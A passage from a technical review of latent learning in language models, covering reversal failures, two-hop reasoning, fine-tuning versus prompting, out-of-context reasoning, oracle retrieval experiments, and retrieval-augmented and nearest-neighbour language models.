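The failure also extends beyond names. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions, and included solved examples for 1,000 of them. The models answered more than 80 percent of the other 100 questions correctly when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7 percent when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

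The comparison with prompting was uneven, however. The prompt contained the one relevant statement and three solved examples, while the fine-tuned model had to distinguish between 90 facts. A fairer test would put the whole dataset in the prompt.

### Joining two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts to study questions that join two facts. They made up 693 people, each married to someone born in a particular city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two facts were in separate training documents, and the question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For 450 of the 693 people, the training data also included this kind of question with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

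The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. All four recalled the separate facts, and they could usually answer the question that combined them if they first wrote out that Russ's spouse was Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probabilities of answers in two of the models, and in both, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question.

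The order of a transformer's layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. The network runs its layers in sequence, so it has to recall Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50 percent. The researchers also trained the first facts into lower layers and the second into higher ones to force the right order, and this didn't help.

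Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer, as in the first fact, than when Hay is the starting point, as in the second. The internal pattern that makes the model produce "Hay" may not be one that it can use to look up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation for failed reversals. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model then reads it as new input.

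Llama 3 8B answered some of the joint questions immediately when both facts were in the prompt, even though the prompt also contained facts about ten other couples. It also answered some when both facts had been in the same training document. The second result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a document containing Russ, Hay and Showing lets the model connect Russ to Showing directly.

The clearest success came from chains with one invented fact and one real one. For example, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 65 percent if it had always combined them correctly. Without written reasoning, it scored about 20 percent, less than a third of that.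 No training document could have contained the answers, so the model must have combined facts from its weights to get these right.

It is unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Perhaps a name such as Scala had already appeared in earlier training both as an answer and as a starting point, so that the model's representations of it in those two roles were better matched. Balesni and colleagues leave the question open, and they warn that an artificial set-up can hide an ability that models have, just as real facts can make memorised answers look like reasoning.

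### The same data by fine-tuning and by prompting

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison much more even. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and supplied each training set either by fine-tuning or in the prompt. The whole training set went in the prompt except with the largest datasets, where they included only an eighth of the documents because many facts were repeated and the model did worse when the context was very long. Each question had several candidate answers, and they counted the one to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

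The first experiment used the fictional celebrities, and each question offered one right name and three wrong ones. Before any training, the model scored close to chance, which confirms that it could not guess the answers. Its score on the reversals was nearly perfect with the dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, and those names were wrong for these questions. The gap between zero and nearly perfect therefore has two causes: the model couldn't use the fact in reverse, and it had acquired a strong bias towards other answers.

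The other datasets used nonsense words, so that nothing from the model's earlier training could help. One had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested the model on whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities. Another dataset had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, probably because some valid conclusions resemble what simple word association would produce, but prompting did much better than fine-tuning.

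The most realistic dataset was the semantic structure benchmark, which has 110 categories of animals and objects arranged in a hierarchy. Each category has its own properties and inherits those of the categories above it. The structure comes from the real world, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, one document might state that gruds are a type of abmes and another that abmes are rony. The 2,200 training documents were 4 to 20 sentences long, written somewhat like encyclopaedia articles, and together contained every fact that the tests required. The wrong answers were true of something else in the dataset, so a model could not identify the right answer just by its familiar wording.

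| Test | What the model has to do | Prompting compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Recognise a trained fact in new words, in the same direction | Somewhat better |
| Reversal | Go from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Clearly better |
| Syllogism | Conclude that gruds are rony | Clearly better |
| Held-out category | Infer everything about a category from its parent category alone | Hardly better; difficult for both |

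Fine-tuning did better than chance on these reversals, but not on the celebrity ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding facts helped. For example, suppose the training data state that birds include eagles, and elsewhere that eagles have wings. A model that links wings with birds can then get from eagles to birds by association, without reversing the original statement. Real knowledge is often redundant in this way, so results on the isolated celebrity facts probably overstate how often reversals fail in practice.

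Putting documents in the prompt hardly helped with the held-out categories, which may weaken the case for memory. Some of the necessary facts may have been missing, since the researchers cut the largest datasets to an eighth for prompting. But if the facts were there and the model still couldn't combine them, a store that retrieved the right documents would not have helped either. A smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms, so bringing facts back into context helps only as much as the model can reason about them.

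A preliminary experiment tested how well a model learned a procedure instead of facts. The researchers invented an operation on mathematical expressions that is a little like taking a derivative but follows different rules. They held out some combinations of rules from the examples. Prompting was usually better with few examples, while fine-tuning improved steadily as more were added. To the researchers' surprise, the model did about as well on the held-out combinations as on new examples of familiar ones, so this kind of recombination did not cause the difficulty that reversals did.

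Nonsense words may have made prompting look worse than it is, because the prompted model's score fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They used only Gemini models that are now old, although other researchers had already found the separate effects in several model families.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write down the reversed fact, and its developers can then train it on that sentence. This is a form of data augmentation, which adds rewritten or inferred versions of the training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local method, a model rephrased and reversed one sentence at a time. In the global method, it received the full training set together with one document and inferred what followed from combining that document with the others.

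Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset scored almost the same as prompting on the celebrity reversals and often did better than prompting on the semantic structure benchmark. It also improved results on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms, and even rephrased versions of trained facts. The global method was generally slightly better than the other.

Training on each sentence separately, rather than on whole documents, improved the results when the data included the added inferences, but sometimes made them worse when it didn't. Splitting probably helped because a sentence changes the network's weights very little if the text before it already makes it predictable. After a document states that femp are heavier than glon, the sentence "glon are lighter than femp" has a high probability, so training on it has little effect. On its own, the same sentence is harder to predict, and the network has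 to store the fact in that form.

These results weaken the case for an external store, because the model could answer from its weights once the training text stated the inferences explicitly. The method needs extra computation before training but no search to answer a question. But someone has to anticipate which inferences will be useful. The local method's instructions included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" became "zax are shorter than trillips", so the researchers had effectively built preparation for the reversal test into the method.

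### The Pangolin chatbot

Other experiments found that fine-tuned models can use a fact in a new way without having seen the inference spelled out. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model recalls a fact from training and uses it to respond to a prompt that does not contain it.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One document said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The training data had no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked each model to reply as Pangolin, or as Latent AI's chatbot, to a question such as what the weather was like. The version that named only the company was harder, because the model had to connect Latent AI to Pangolin and Pangolin to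 German, then reply in German.

Models trained on repeated copies of the same descriptions scored about zero. When a tenth of the training examples were paraphrases, models scored clearly above the 2 percent that GPT-3 scored without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, models succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better. The descriptions of fictional celebrities were also paraphrased, but the paraphrases always kept the name and the description in their original order, so the model had no training examples in the order the test used.

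This looks like a counterexample to the claim that networks fail at latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues reply in *Latent learning* that the networks may have used associative cues to reach the answer, even if it took several steps of association. They add that accuracy in such studies is usually low.

Their experiments show that cues can have this effect. They trained small transformers from scratch on two versions of a larger semantic structure benchmark. In the first, things in the same category shared many properties, and the plain model did fairly well on reversals. In the second, the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so they had similar associations. Accuracy fell, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from association.

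The reply is only partly successful, because it also narrows the original claim. A model that gets from Latent AI to Pangolin to German has combined two separate documents to do something it was not trained to do, whether or not we call the steps associative. This is also more than the simple theory allows, since the one-layer transformer of Zhu, Huang and colleagues could not join two facts it had learned separately. The Pangolin result is still compatible with a specific difficulty in reversing facts, because both steps run in the same direction as the sentences quoted above.

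### Running programs from memory

Association is a less plausible explanation for the results in *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model can run a program after only reading its code in training. The programs were short, randomly generated Python functions that took one whole number and returned another. The code doesn't state what the function returns for a particular number, so the model has to work it out.

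The first stage of training used the code of 100 functions and worked examples of running them. The second used the code of 100 other functions, without examples. Each test question gave the name of a function from the second stage and an input, but not the code. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, answered 37 percent correctly, compared with zero before training. Neither stage alone helped much. Training on a function's code once in each of five passes through the data helped about as much as training on up to 100 examples of running it.

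The models did better when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Those results may overstate what they can do directly from their weights, because each step a model writes becomes part of its context. But the models also got some answers right with no written steps. GPT-4o could sometimes give the result of running two functions in succession after learning them separately, though the smaller models couldn't do this without writing out steps.

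Cook and colleagues also taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the model learned a cipher from its code, it did about equally well on common and uncommon shifts, though somewhat better on very small and very large ones. When it learned from examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, it did worse on the rare ones. In this case, learning from the code, a general description of the cipher, transferred better than learning from examples.

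The first stage of training probably explains why this works when celebrity reversals do not. It taught the model that it would later have to run code it had read, so the weights could come to store new code in a usable form. Running these particular functions was a latent test, but training had rewarded running functions in general. The prompt also gave the function's name, which came before the code in the training text, so the model never had to recall anything backwards. Even so, it was less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt.

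### A comparison on formal languages

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, dispute the common view that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning. They point out that earlier studies often compared the two methods using different models or different numbers of examples, or fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. Raw probabilities also aren't comparable between the two methods, since both the weights and the prompt differ.

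Their own test used formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as sequences of digits, that follow an exact grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from a language, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They then measured the chance that a model found a new grammatical string more probable than a string with a single error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

All the models passed 0.99 with fine-tuning given enough examples, such as 512. With prompts of up to 32 examples, which every model could fit, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Most models also did better with fine-tuning than with prompting when given the same number of examples. Prompting worked worst when the strings used tokens the models had rarely seen, much as nonsense names had hurt Gemini.

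Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the altered languages. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. This is out-of-distribution generalisation, but it isn't a latent test, because even a perfect learner could not have worked out the altered rules from the original strings. With the celebrities, by contrast, the training sentence implies the answer to the reversed question.

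The study therefore supports fine-tuning for learning a pattern from many examples, and is consistent with the finding that prompting is better for using a particular fact in a new way. It is also limited, because its models had at most 13 billion weights and no training in following instructions, whereas the Gemini model that did so well with a full dataset in its prompt had that training.

### Learning without reward

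Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim that language models do show latent learning, in a sense closer to that of Blodgett's rats. They trained models on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, which normally makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made all of them more probable without any check on whether they were correct. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original version. The second stage rewarded correct answers in the usual way.

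They report the average score on six sets of mathematical problems:

| Model | Before training (%) | Unrewarded stage only (%) | Reward throughout (%) | Unrewarded, then rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
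| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Training in two stages scored higher than training with reward throughout for every model, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. These differences are small, and two of the six problem sets appear to have only 30 and 40 problems, since their scores move in steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points. Qwen 1.5B gained the most, but 2.5 of its 3.1 points come from three more correct answers on one of these sets and two more on the other.

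The improvement from the unrewarded stage alone is larger. Llama 8B went from 23.0 to 64.4 percent on one set of school problems with no feedback on whether its answers were right. It received no new mathematical information either, so the ability must already have been in the model. If a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, making its typical answers more probable can raise its score. Xiong and colleagues' mathematical proof relies on a similar assumption, that answers that have become more probable than they were in the starting model tend to be the better ones.

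Blodgett's rats, and those of Spence and Lippitt, learned information about a maze that became useful only later. The language models, by contrast, practised solving mathematical problems and were then tested on the same skill. Reinforcing their own answers made them use that existing skill more consistently, but did not require them to store incidental information for a different task.

Xiong and colleagues also trained models to operate phone and computer screens, which is closer to exploring a maze. On these tasks, a model with 3 billion weights gained a lot from the unrewarded stage, while one with 7 billion gained little and became slightly worse on some tests. But the tests again required the kind of action the model had just practised. A closer counterpart to the maze with food and water would be to let a model explore an unfamiliar app without reward, and later ask it to open a menu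 it had passed on the way to something else.

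## Experiments with perfect retrieval

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on artificial data. This gave them control over all of the training, whereas researchers who fine-tune a language model control only the last part. Lampinen and colleagues therefore knew every fact a network had seen and every kind of question it had practised. The paper compared ordinary networks with networks that could also read some of their past training examples while processing an input.

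The study first appeared in September 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in June 2026. In the last round of review, Lampinen and colleagues revised their claims and limitations and added an experiment on how many memories to retrieve. Their list of changes includes no correction to the earlier results.

### Memories chosen by the experimenters

A real memory system has to search its store for something useful. Lampinen and colleagues skipped that step by using what they call oracle retrieval, in which the experimenters ensure that a useful memory is retrieved. In both training and testing, they put 3 to 7 past episodes before the network's current input. Each episode was a training document or, in the maze tasks, a recorded run through a maze. At least one contained information relevant to the task. In all but one version of the maze task, the others were chosen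 at random from the training data, and the network had to work out which to use.

Let $r$ stand for the retrieved episodes and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of the current example. In the text-like tasks, the loss was

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid r, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum covers only the current example, so the network wasn't trained to predict the retrieved text. Training could still improve how the network used that text, because using it better makes the right tokens in the current example more probable. After the same number of training steps, a network with retrieval and one without had learned from the same number of predicted tokens.

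Most of the networks were 12-layer transformers with about 100 million weights, judging by their dimensions. That is tiny for a language model but more than enough for these datasets.

### Codebooks

The codebook task uses substitution ciphers. Each of 4,096 codebooks pairs the same 40 input symbols with outputs from a set of 128. Every codebook has an identifier and contributes 129 training documents. One is the definition, which lists all 40 pairs. Another 64 each encode a string of symbols without the definition, and the other 64 each give the definition followed by an encoded string.

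In some codebooks, a few pairs appear in the definition but never in an encoded string. In the latent test, the network must encode a string made only of symbols from those pairs, without the definition in its input.

A codebook with four symbols is enough to show the problem. Call it K7, and suppose that its encoding exercises use only a and b:

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | K7: a = 19, b = 4, c = 88, d = 51 |
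| Encoding | K7: encode b a a b → 4 19 19 4 |
| Definition and encoding | K7: a = 19, b = 4, c = 88, d = 51; encode a b b → 19 4 4 |
| Latent test | K7: encode d c d → ? |

The right answer is 51 88 51. The network has been trained on "d = 51" under K7 many times, since 65 of a codebook's 129 documents contain the definition. It has also been trained to encode d, because other codebooks use d in their exercises.

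The networks without retrieval passed every test of the separate parts but scored close to zero on the latent test. They could reproduce the definition of a codebook from its identifier, encode new strings of the practised symbols, and encode the unpractised symbols if the definition was in the context.

Limited storage capacity can't be the reason. The codebooks contain 163,840 pairs in total, and each pair's output is one of 128, which takes 7 bits to specify, so the whole set needs about 1.1 million bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a network can store 3.6 bits per weight, so one of this size could hold roughly 360 million bits.

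The weight table with four entities suggests a better explanation. In a definition, 51 comes straight after d, so training strengthens that step. In an encoding exercise, the network has to produce the output after the whole string, and training under K7 has rewarded only 4 and 19 there. Raising the probability of those two lowers the probability of everything else, so the exercises may even have made 51 less likely.

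Suppose the experimenters retrieve K7's definition along with some documents from other codebooks, including one for K31 in which d = 7. To encode d, the network has to find the document that starts with K7, find d in it and copy the 51 that follows. If it matches only the symbol, it may copy the 7. This is close to what it was trained to do on documents that combine a definition with an encoding, except that the definition is now in a separate document among others. With retrieval, the networks did very well on the latent test and about as well as before on the ordinary tests.

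### Reversals with thousands of examples

In the experiment with fictional celebrities, only 30 facts appeared in both orders. Lampinen and colleagues supplied far more in their simple reversals task, which has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax".

The training data contained all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse. The other 200 reversals were held out for the latent test. The experimenters added random tokens before and after each sentence to avoid exact repeats. About an eighth of the training examples contained both directions of a fact, but none of these included a held-out reversal.

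The training data included 99 percent of the facts in both directions. The network could reverse a fact that was in its context, but it still scored close to zero on the held-out reversals. With retrieval, it got most of them right.

This fits a result from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who compared methods that train a network to fill in hidden words. Across four sets of reversal tests, models learned to reverse a fact only if they had to predict its first entity during training. For the held-out facts here, the model never had to predict "dax" after "fep" during training.

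The near-zero score is harder to reconcile with Wang and Sun's success on missing reversals. Longer training or a different way of representing the entities might have helped the networks without retrieval here too.

### Facts in more natural text

The other text task adapts the semantic structure benchmark that Lampinen and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. They made nine more copies of its hierarchy of 110 categories, for a total of 1,100, and generated 11,000 documents. They also raised the number of candidate answers per question from 4 to 64, so a random guess is right 1.6 percent of the time.

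Retrieval helped much less here. In the version with strong associative cues, the ordinary network could already reach many answers by association, so retrieval had less to add. In the version with weaker cues and more similar wrong answers, both networks did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage.

The network with retrieval also got worse. If it had been reading its answers off the retrieved documents, weaker associations should have made little difference, so it was probably still relying on those associations to some extent. The more similar wrong answers may also have made the documents easier to misread.

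Lampinen and colleagues think retrieval did so little here because these documents rarely state a fact and then use it in another form. The network therefore had few chances to learn to draw inferences from its context. An experiment in which they removed such practice from the other tasks supports this explanation.

### Mazes

The maze task is a computer version of the latent learning experiments on rats. An agent moves through a grid of rooms, each three squares by three, and sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Twenty objects lie about the maze, and a cue indicates which one the agent has to reach. In each maze, 15 of the objects serve as goals during training, while the agent passes the other 5 many times but never has to reach them. These 5 differ from maze to maze, so an agent can't learn to ignore some kinds of object.

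In one version, the agents learned by imitation in 100 mazes of 25 rooms, drawn as text characters. They trained to predict each next token in records of the best possible routes. In the other, the agents learned by reinforcement, from images, in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms. During training, they also had to reconstruct what they saw. Without that task, an agent might fail simply because it had learned to ignore objects that weren't its goal.

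The reinforcement learning agents met some mazes far more often than others. The chance of getting the maze at rank $k$ was proportional to $1/k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{k\,H}, \qquad H = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} \frac{1}{j} \approx 8.6$$

The most common maze therefore came up in about one episode in nine, and the rarest in about one in 26,000. In each episode, the agent had to find five goals in a row in the same maze. An agent that often has to find several goals in an unfamiliar maze does better if it remembers what it passed on the way to the first. Such a skewed distribution is usually called *Zipfian*. According to *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning*, earlier work had found that this kind of distribution lets a network learn from its weights and from its context at the same time.

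In both versions, agents with retrieval reached the 5 untrained objects significantly more often than agents without it, but they still did much worse on those objects than on the 15 trained ones. The agents without retrieval scored above zero because an agent wandering around a maze will sometimes come across the right object.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning task is harder because a memory has to guide a long series of moves, whereas a reversal requires only one name. The agents also retrieved internal states that the network had computed during the original run, while in the text tasks the network read each retrieved document afresh. The network's weights had changed since then, so the old states may have been harder to interpret. Without this problem, the benefit of retrieval might be larger.

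### Learning to use what is in context

Retrieval was not enough on its own, which may be the most useful finding for anyone building such a system. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with oracle retrieval but removed the training examples that reward learning from context. For reversals, these were the examples in which a fact appears in both directions.

| Latent test | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval without practice in using context |
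|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Close to zero | High | About 6% |
| Simple reversals | Close to zero | High | About 12% |
| Mazes (reinforcement learning) | Low | Clearly higher, but well below trained goals | Failed |

For the mazes, taking out the practice meant giving the agent one goal per episode instead of five. In all three tasks, the networks still did well on what they had trained for.

This is surprising, because the network was given a relevant memory throughout training and could have learned to use it. Perhaps it mostly didn't because its weights could eventually supply every training answer on their own. Once they do, the loss is low and reading the memories brings little further improvement. A short example that states a fact and then reverses it may make reading easier to learn before the weights can supply the answers. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the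 explanation resembles what Russin and colleagues found with people and networks, where success by one route left little error to drive learning by the other.

An earlier study also suggests that how a network uses its context depends on its training. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave transformers examples with two features and tested them on a combination they had not seen. For example, if blue circles and red circles belong to group 0 and red squares belong to group 1, the transformer must decide which group a blue square belongs to.

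A learner that looks for the simplest rule will find that shape alone separates the groups, and will put the blue square in group 1. A learner that compares whole examples has no basis for choosing a group, because the blue square is equally similar to the blue circle in group 0, which shares its colour, and the red square in group 1, which shares its shape.

Transformers always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights. When they had the examples in context, after practice on tasks that either strategy could solve, they chose the two groups equally often, as we would expect if they were comparing by similarity. So here learning in the weights produced the more abstract generalisation, the opposite of what one might expect from the work on reversals.

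Chan and colleagues then tried a similar test, using words for shapes and colours, on a language model with 70 billion weights. It followed rules in context to some degree, while a model with 1 billion weights hardly did. They also got a small transformer to follow rules in context by training it on sequences that required them. They suspect that ordinary language has the same effect on large models, because it is full of rule-like patterns.

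Networks therefore do not always generalise better from context. Learning in the weights may work as well or better when the task is to extract a pattern from many examples, as in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on formal languages.

A large language model has probably had plenty of the practice that the small networks needed, since people often state a fact in a document and then restate it or draw a conclusion from it. An agent that trains on one short task at a time may not have had that practice, so adding a memory could help it less than expected even if the search always found the right episode.

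### Other explanations for the gains

Retrieval gives a network a relevant memory, but it also makes the input much longer, up to eight times as long in the codebook task, and increases the computation for each answer. Lampinen and colleagues ran several further experiments to test whether the longer input or the added computation could explain the results.

Ordinary networks were also trained on larger batches, with more examples at each step, to match the extra text that retrieval supplied. Unlike the networks with retrieval, they learned from the additional tokens, but their scores on the latent tests for codebooks and reversals barely changed.

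In another experiment, they still retrieved documents, but only irrelevant ones, in both training and testing. The benefit disappeared, though it should have survived if it came from longer inputs, extra computation or the variety of contexts in which each fact appeared. The network also did slightly worse on ordinary questions about the reversal facts. This is the most convincing check, because almost nothing changed except whether the retrieved documents were relevant.

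The experiments with imitation agents varied the length of the training sequences from 256 to 1,024 tokens and again tested larger batches and longer inputs without retrieval. The larger batches and longer inputs helped somewhat when the original sequences were very short, but made little difference otherwise. Retrieval gave much larger gains.

The number of mazes mattered a lot for reinforcement learning. With 100 mazes instead of 3,072, even agents with retrieval failed to generalise well to the untrained objects. The imitation agents generalised well with 100, and they also had only one goal per episode. Lampinen and colleagues could not say why, but they mention the different training signals and the different ways of presenting the maze as possible causes. Another possible cause is that the experimenters gave the imitation agents no irrelevant runs to sort through.

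Retrieval helped even though the networks had already trained on the relevant documents and could recall them, so the gain came from being able to read them again. In many earlier studies of retrieval, the retrieved text might already have contained the answer in the form the question required, and training on that text might have worked equally well. In these experiments, training did not work as well. Some readers will still find the main result unsurprising, because a network that can reverse a sentence in its context should be able to answer once the sentence is there. Lampinen and colleagues partly accept this, and they write that at some level their point only restates that retrieval-augmented generation can be useful. But it was not obvious in advance that the benefit would nearly vanish without practice in using context.

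### What a search would have to find

Lampinen and colleagues write that the experiments "deliberately sidestep the difficult problem of how to do effective memory retrieval". They point out that people often fail to recall things they know, and they expect that in practice a system will be limited by whether it can pick out the right experience from many that might be relevant. They therefore think a system will probably benefit from several overlapping solutions, including some that work during training.

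The oracle helped more on some tasks than on others. By a rough calculation, a simple search for the identifier would do nearly as well on the codebooks. The search returns the 129 documents about K7, and 65 of them contain the definition, so a system that picked seven at random would miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

The reversals are harder. Each entity is the first term of 20 facts and, on average, the second term of another 20, so a search for "fep" returns about 40 facts, only one of which is useful. Picking three at random would find it less than 8 percent of the time. To do better, the search has to connect "meeker" with "fiercer", so it needs some information about how the relations fit together before the network has read anything.

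In the imitation version of the mazes, the experimenters gave much more help. They chose runs from the right maze in which the target object was either the goal or visible along the way. They also had to choose runs that began at or near the agent's current position. Suppose an agent has to reach a red sphere, and the retrieved run starts beside the agent and passes the sphere after nine steps on the way to a blue pyramid. The agent can copy the first nine moves and then leave the run's path to reach the sphere. This still takes some flexibility, because the original run had a different goal.

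But it requires much less than Tolman attributed to his rats. If the agent started on the far side of the maze, it would have to work out where it was relative to the recorded route, and perhaps combine several runs. The need for the filter suggests that these agents could not do this well. Lampinen and colleagues describe no such filter for the reinforcement learning agents, so their gains are somewhat better evidence that a memory can support a new route.

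The distractors were also easier to dismiss than those a real search would return, because they were random documents about other entities. A search for "fep" would return other facts about fep, and some of them might look like the answer.

A system can improve its chance of finding the right memory by retrieving more of them, but this has a cost. Let $q(k)$ be the chance that the right memory is among $k$ retrieved ones, and $a(k)$ the network's accuracy when it is. If the network nearly always fails without the right memory, its overall accuracy is about

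$$q(k) \times a(k)$$

In an experiment that Lampinen and colleagues added for the journal version, scores on the latent tests fell as the number of retrieved memories rose, with the amount of training data fixed. Raising $k$ therefore lowers $a$, the chance that the network answers correctly when it has the right memory, but it also raises $q$, the chance that the search finds that memory. As an invented example, a search might find the right memory 60 percent of the time with 3 results, 80 percent with 7 and 90 percent with 20. If the network then answered correctly 95, 85 and 60 percent of the time, the overall scores would be 57, 68 and 54 percent. Oracle retrieval fixes $q$ at 1, so the experiments measure only $a$.

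## Language models with working retrieval

Oracle retrieval guarantees the right memory, but a working system has to search for it. Its designers also have to choose how the system uses what it finds. Some systems put the retrieved text, such as "Plato taught Aristotle", into the prompt, where the model can read it. Others use the text only to adjust the probabilities of the next word, without showing it to the model.

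### Passages in the prompt

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system that gave the first method its name. The system's store was the December 2018 version of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage $z$ into an embedding $\mathbf{d}(z)$, a list of numbers that is similar for related texts. A second network turned the question $x$ into an embedding $\mathbf{q}(x)$. Each passage's score was the inner product $\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)$, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

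The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores and joins each one to the question. A language model with 400 million weights then computes how probable an answer $y$ is given each passage, and the system averages over the passages according to how well they matched:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, the model with retrieval gave exactly the right answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, its accuracy was only 11.8 percent. Those correct answers may have come from clues in the passages or from the model's own weights. The weights certainly contributed in other cases. For instance, once the model had begun the title "The Sun Also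 Rises", it could finish the title without help from any passage.

Lewis and colleagues trained the search in this system to find passages that help answer questions, rather than relying on resemblance alone. They started from an existing retriever that had already learned to find passages containing the answers to quiz and search questions, then trained its question network further so that questions moved closer to passages that led to right answers. This should help with more questions of the same sort. The retriever has had no such training for kinds of question that never came up, so using it on them is something like a latent test of the retriever itself.

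Reversed facts should be among the easier cases, because a search for Aristotle's name can find "Plato taught Aristotle" whichever way the question is phrased. The search may also return "Aristotle taught Alexander", but a model that reads both sentences can tell which one answers the question.

### Stored contexts and their next words

To build the nearest-neighbour language model, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a collection of text. At every position they saved the internal vector $k_i$ that the model had computed for the preceding text and the word $v_i$ that came next. For 103 million words of Wikipedia, this made 103 million entries.

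To predict a word, the system computes the vector $f(x)$ for the current text $x$ and finds the nearest stored vectors, usually 1,024 of them. Each neighbour adds to the probability of its own next word, and closer neighbours add more:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The system then mixes this prediction with the model's ordinary one:

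$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

A weight of $\lambda = 0.25$ worked best when the store and the test text came from the same source. A weight of 0.65 worked better when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books using a store of books.

Suppose the next word is a rare surname. The model alone gives it a probability of 0.02, but several stored contexts are close to the current one and the neighbours give it 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the result is

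$$0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.165$$

which is about eight times the original figure. If the search finds no entry with the surname, $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is zero and the probability falls to 0.015. In terms of the training loss, $-\log p$, finding the word saves 2.11 and missing it costs 0.29. The mixture would therefore pay off on average even if the search found such words only 12 percent of the time. A system like this can make many individual predictions slightly worse and still look better overall.

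Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval lowered their language model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 when the store held only the model's own training text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. As in the oracle experiments, text was still worth consulting after the network had trained on it. They also compared retrieving text with training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. From the examples they inspected, they thought retrieval helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

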